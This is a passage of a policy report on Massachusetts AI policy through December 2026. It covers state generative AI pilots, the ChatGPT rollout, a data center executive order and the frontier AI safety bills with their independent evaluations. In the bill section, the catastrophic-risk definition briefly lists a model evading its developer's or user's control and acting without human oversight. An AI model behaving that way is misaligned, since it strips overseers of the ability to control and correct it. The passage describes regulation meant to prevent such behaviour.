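InnovateMA, the partnership with Northeastern University, began in mid-January 2024, a month before Healey created the task force. Students on work placements started with four projects: a tool to help call center staff at MassHealth, the state's Medicaid program, find policy documents; a similar one for highway engineers; a guide to Boston's paratransit service; and a tool to predict who could get environmental grants.

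*GenAI* (2025), a May presentation by the Executive Office of Technology Services and Security, reports two six-month student cohorts in 2024. It describes working versions of three of the four tools but does not mention the paratransit tool. The grants tool had become a search aid that lets applicants work out their own eligibility, which is safer than having a program predict it. The highway tool, a chatbot called HEKA, still appears on the technology office's website.

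EOTSS also gave staff a "sandbox", a closed environment for testing generative AI without their data being used to train public tools. More than 150 people used it and built over 30 pilots. One analyzed MassHealth claims to identify members likely to become expensive to treat. Such predictions could get patients help earlier, but could harm them if used to limit care, so they need closer review than a document search. The presentation includes no error rates or measurements of time saved for any of the tools.

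The rollout of ChatGPT in 2026 was far larger. WBUR's *Inside the push for faster AI adoption in Mass* (2026) reports that around 40,000 state workers would get the assistant. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Technology Services and Security calls Massachusetts the first state to deploy ChatGPT across its executive branch. At about the same time, Healey announced a partnership with Google to offer free AI training to every resident.

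Detailed objections to the rollout from state employees' unions are hard to find. The wider worry is that AI will replace workers or make decisions about them, and the Massachusetts AFL-CIO had already campaigned for limits on automated decisions. In June 2026, Healey responded to the fear of job losses by saying, "I don't want workers to get run over by AI," according to WBUR's *3 takeaways from our interview with Gov. Maura Healey* (2026). She argued that ignoring the technology would not protect anyone and said she wanted "AI fluency". Under EOTSS's principles, employees must check what AI systems produce and remain accountable for their decisions, and the office will consult "labor partners" as it refines the tools.

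Training should help people whose jobs change, but it does much less for those whose jobs disappear. A promise of consultation does not give workers a veto or a right to appeal. The administration's response therefore offers more on skills than on the limits the AFL-CIO wanted.

### The data center order

In the summer of 2026 Healey began to restrict the large data centers that supply AI computing. On June 25 she published the state's expectations for developers and stopped accepting applications for a sales tax exemption for data centers. The exemption is in state law, so she could pause applications but not repeal it. On September 8 she signed Executive Order 658 (Massachusetts Governor's Office, *No. 658*), whose preamble says that residents should not bear the costs of data centers' energy and water needs.

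*Massachusetts Will Require New Data Centers to Use Clean Energy* (Ryan and Chediak, 2026) reports that the restrictions apply to data centers with a peak demand above 25 megawatts. Developers must invest in their own clean energy or pay into a fund that benefits the state's electricity customers. They also need local approval before they can seek state permits, which means signing a community benefits agreement with the host city or town that meets state standards, according to *Data centers will be subjected to local approvals under Healey order* (Kuznitz, 2026). The rule covers projects already pending.

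High energy and property costs had kept most large data centers out of Massachusetts, and Healey said she wanted to act before interest grew. In *AI data centers are coming for Massachusetts*, Tyndal (2026) called the order an important step but argued that its protections were not enough.

The order appears to conflict little with the Hub's current plans. If each processor needs roughly two kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 1,000 processors in Holyoke would draw about 2 megawatts, less than a tenth of the threshold. They would also sit in an existing center and run on hydroelectric power. *AI experts say Healey's order restricting data center construction in Mass* (Adame, 2026) reports that one expert thought it was too early to tell whether the order conflicts with the strategy of expanding access to computing. The order also gives some force to the task force's environmental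 principle.

The two policies would conflict if the Hub, or a company it hoped to attract, wanted to build a site above 25 megawatts. The largest clusters for training frontier models use far more than that. But the task force hoped only that frontier companies would base development teams in Massachusetts, and those teams can use computers in other states.

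## The task force and state AI legislation (2025 to December 2026)

The task force called for dialogue with lawmakers but drafted no AI rules. The main proposal to regulate the most capable AI systems in Massachusetts came from Senator Barry Finegold, who was not on the task force. In January 2023, before the task force existed, he filed a bill on generative AI, which the Legislature lists as *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023).

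His later proposal concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models, which the bills define by the computing power used to train them. In July 2026 the Senate passed a version of it as part of a large economic development bill. The House version has no frontier model rules, and the two chambers were still negotiating in early December.

### From S.37 to S.2630

Finegold filed S.37 on January 17, 2025, a few weeks after the task force reported. The bill, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025), combined a fund for AI companies with strict duties for developers.

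The Artificial Intelligence Innovation Trust Fund would have made grants to companies that develop or use AI in the industries listed in the Mass Leads Act. It could also have paid for entrepreneurship programs and for research through MassTech. In his summary, which the Legislature publishes with the bill, Finegold said the fund would "support the work of MassTech's AI Hub". The secretary of economic development would have run the fund, but the bill put no money into it. The bill also required the secretary of elder affairs to certify the fund's revenue estimates, presumably because the wording was left over from another fund.

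The duties would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a computing cost above $100 million, and to developers of some models adapted from them. Before training such a model, a developer would need a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down promptly. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An outside investigator would check compliance every year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Many of these terms match California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

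S.37 also required operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 calculations per second to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The AI Hub's system in Holyoke would probably have been too small for this rule. If each of 1,000 processors performs about 10^16 calculations per second, the whole system reaches 10^19, a tenth of the threshold.

In October 2025 the legislature's technology committee replaced S.37 with a new draft, S.2630. The new draft drops the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing dangerous models, the annual investigation and the rules for computing clusters. It would instead require large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The committee kept the trust fund and the reference to elder affairs, and added a plan for a public computing cloud called MassCompute. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's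 history of the bill, the committee reported it favorably on October 16 and sent it to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means.

The redraft's regulatory chapter shares its name and much of its wording with California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom had signed a few weeks earlier. MassCompute corresponds to a California plan called CalCompute. The committee therefore seems to have replaced one California model with a milder one that had already become law.

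### How the Senate bill took shape

On July 16, 2026, the Senate Committee on Ways and Means put the frontier AI rules into its version of the economic development bill (Massachusetts Legislature, *Senate No. 3178*). A week later, Senator Michael Rush offered an amendment to add regular risk reports, annual audits and independent evaluations (Massachusetts Legislature, *Senate No. 3224*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill, a $575.4 million borrowing package, just after midnight on July 24 (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026).

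The resulting text, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment S.3228* (2026), is S.3178 as amended. The bill's official history does not list Rush's amendment separately, but *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) confirms that the Senate's bill includes the evaluations.

| Provision | S.37 (January 2025) | S.2630 (October 2025) | Senate bill (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
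| Models covered | Over 10^26 calculations and $100 million in computing, plus some adapted models | Over 10^26 calculations | Over 10^26 calculations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | All developers of covered models | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
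| Mandatory outside review | Annual investigation of compliance | None | Annual audit of compliance, plus an independent evaluation at least every 120 days |
| Maximum civil penalty | 5 percent of the model's computing cost, then 15 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Senate strengthened S.2630 in smaller ways as well. Under the October draft, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, counted as a critical safety incident only if someone died or was injured. S.3178 removes that condition. It also requires developers to assess whether their models could automate AI research and so make other risks harder to control.

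The chapter on frontier AI no longer includes MassCompute. It is unclear whether the trust fund remains elsewhere in the bill, though the Ways and Means version included $75 million for AI development and application.

### Which developers and risks the Senate bill covers

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers would have to publish basic facts about each model, report safety incidents and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. The startups and university teams that the AI Hub supports are very unlikely to come near the computing threshold, since the Hub's grants pay for models built for a single task.

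As training becomes more efficient, a developer may be able to build a dangerous model that falls below the threshold of 10^26 calculations. S.37 would have required the state technology secretary to update the threshold every year by regulation. Under S.3178, the attorney general can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

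- Give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- Evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes falls in share prices and information that people could easily find elsewhere. It also leaves out most of the harms that Healey had asked the task force to consider, such as bias and violations of privacy.

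Each large developer would have to publish a framework explaining how it identifies and addresses catastrophic risks and how it protects its models from theft. The framework would have to include models that the company uses only internally, and the developer would have to follow it and review it at least once a year. The developer would also have to report a critical safety incident to the attorney general within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

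### Independent evaluations and enforcement

Rush's amendment would require a large developer to publish a risk report at least every 180 days, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. The developer would then have to hire an outside evaluator within 30 days, and an evaluation would have to take place at least every 120 days regardless. A developer could therefore publish two reports in a year but need about three evaluations, so some evaluators would review a report that had already been evaluated.

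The evaluator would independently assess each type of catastrophic risk and say whether it disagreed with the developer's assessment. It would have access to unredacted documents and to the developer's most capable models, including unreleased ones. The developer could require the evaluator to work on site and could restrict note-taking. The evaluator would publish its findings within 30 days of delivering them, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and national security.

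The developer would normally choose and pay the evaluator, which gives evaluators a reason to avoid offending their clients. The amendment forbids payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose their funding and other work for the developer. It also directs the attorney general to set standards for evaluators and allows a public rating system. These measures would reduce the conflict of interest, but the attorney general would have a year to develop the standards, and the first evaluations could begin on January 1, 2027, before any exist.

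Only the attorney general could sue for penalties. The maximum for a first violation, $1 million, is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Penalties would apply to missing or inadequate documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework. An evaluator's finding that a model is dangerous would not alone lead to a penalty, and Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development. The bill relies mainly on publicity and the risk that a company would look reckless if it ignored a critical evaluation.

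Illinois also requires an outside audit, but only once a year and mainly to check whether companies follow their own safety guidelines. The Massachusetts bill includes a similar audit. Its additional evaluations would catch guidelines that are too weak, which such an audit can miss if the company follows them fully.

Ryan calls the 120-day reviews a first for a US state. In early September, California passed a law on "Independent Verification Organizations" that can test frontier models before release. *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) presents the law as a framework for such testing, so Massachusetts may still be the first state to make evaluations of this kind mandatory.

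### Links to the task force

The trust fund is the best-documented link, since Finegold said it would support the AI Hub. Its name and purpose also resemble those of the AI Innovation Fund that the task force proposed. He may have taken the idea from the task force's report, published a few weeks before he filed S.37. But plans for the Hub were public before the report came out, so he did not need the report to learn of them.

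The second link is that the two legislators who had served on the task force, Senator Michael Moore and Representative Tricia Farley-Bouvier, chaired the committee that rewrote S.37. Moore also signed the committee's October 2025 report. The leaders of the two chambers probably put them on the task force because they already led the legislature's work on technology, so this overlap would be likely even if the task force had no effect on the bill.

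The redraft borrowed from California, which explains MassCompute better than the task force's own interest in shared public computing does. MassCompute would have competed with the Hub to some extent. The state had already committed money to the Holyoke system, but under the redraft a new 14-member group would have planned a separate, fully owned cloud, preferably at public colleges. The group would have included three labor representatives and three members from fields such as ethics and consumer rights, giving workers and consumers more seats than they had on the task force.

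There is no good evidence that the task force influenced the safety rules themselves. It did not discuss catastrophic risks, and neither S.37 nor S.2630 mentions the task force. The rules are much closer to measures in other states than to the task force's work. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups the Massachusetts proposal with measures in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

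Other bills come closer to what the task force was asked to study. In February 2026 the House passed two bills on AI in election advertising, which address one form of misleading AI-generated content. The pending Massachusetts Data Privacy Act, S.2608, which the Senate has passed, would let people opt out of automated profiling. Unlike the task force's privacy rules, the act would apply to companies outside the Data Commons. It would not settle whether hospitals need patients' permission to share their records in the Commons.

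### Supporters and opponents

The bill has divided the AI companies it would regulate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, citing The Information, reports that AI safety groups also support the bill and that Google has joined OpenAI in opposing it. Anthropic's support is more persuasive than praise from a company the bill wouldn't regulate, but Anthropic could still benefit if the evaluations cost its competitors more.

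OpenAI wants states to adopt a uniform standard based on the Illinois law. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed that law, according to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months.

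OpenAI also argues that the evaluations would delay models that could defend against cyberattacks. Rush's amendment does not require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would be indirect. For example, releases could slow down if the same few safety staff had to prepare them and answer evaluators' questions. The objection would be much stronger against a bill that required approval before each release.

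The shortage of evaluators is a more serious problem. When Illinois was considering its audit requirement, industry groups objected that there were no certified auditors or agreed methods. The NYU center found this argument weak. The argument is stronger in Massachusetts, because judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon is harder than checking whether a company followed its own rules.

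Evaluations may also be expensive. Albergotti, who doubts that oversight laws can keep up with the technology, notes that the evaluator METR needed AI use worth $400,000 to investigate a single hacking incident. Three evaluations a year at that price would come to $1.2 million before staff costs. A company with $500 million in revenue could afford this, but enough qualified organizations would also have to be available to do the work.

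At an October event where Anthropic's logo appeared on the stage, Finegold said that regulating AI should be a federal priority but that states should step in with safeguards (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*).

Healey left the safeguards out of the economic development bill she filed in 2026. In September she called for federal guardrails on AI. She does not appear to have taken a public position on the Senate's text, and her preference for federal action does not show whether she supports it, since Finegold also prefers federal action. She has reasons for caution, because her administration is trying to attract AI companies and OpenAI supplies ChatGPT to state employees.

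### The bill in December 2026

The House passed its version of the economic development bill on July 8 by 148 votes to 2, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026). The House had already reworked Healey's proposal into a $425.1 million package that left out her main initiative, the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported in *House readies $425M economic bill, minus Healey's centerpiece proposal* (2026).

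Representative Mark Cusack proposed adding AI rules to the House bill in *Amendment #166 to H5562*. The amendment resembles the Senate's text but requires evaluations every 180 days starting in July 2027, on the same schedule as the risk reports. The House passed its bill without these rules, so the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation lists "AI Transparency" among the policies found only in the Senate version.

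On July 30 the House rejected the Senate's text, the Senate insisted on it, and the two chambers appointed a conference committee. Conference committees have three members from each chamber, including one from its minority party. The Massachusetts Legislature's *FY 2026 Budget Conference Committee* explains that the members negotiate a single compromise bill and return it to both chambers for a final vote. The committee could keep, weaken or drop the AI rules, and Cusack's amendment is an obvious middle position.

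The Senate's negotiators are Finegold, Michael Rodrigues and Peter Durant, and the House's are Aaron Michlewitz, Carole Fiola and Michael Soter. Rodrigues and Michlewitz chair their chambers' Ways and Means committees. Mahoney (2026), *Competitiveness Priorities for An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth*, a July letter from the Massachusetts High Technology Council, addresses Finegold and Fiola as the chairs for economic development. Finegold is a committed defender of the AI rules, but as a negotiator he must also bargain over the rest of the bill, which ranges from housing to cryptocurrency kiosks (Massachusetts Senate, *Economic Development Bill*, 2026).

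July 31 used to be the practical deadline for major bills. New rules let lawmakers hold formal sessions after that date to vote on bills that come out of conference committee, as Healy (2026) explains in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*. They need a formal session for this bill because its borrowing requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

*Beacon Hill Roll Call* (Katzen, 2026) reported on December 4 that neither chamber had held a roll-call vote the week before. The talks were still unresolved on December 3, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). Michlewitz had said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in conference, while Rodrigues was optimistic.

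The session ends on January 5, 2027, and unfinished bills do not carry over. If the legislature passes the bill in the last ten days of the session, Healey could also stop it by leaving it unsigned. If the bill fails, Finegold would have to file his proposal again in the session that begins on January 6.
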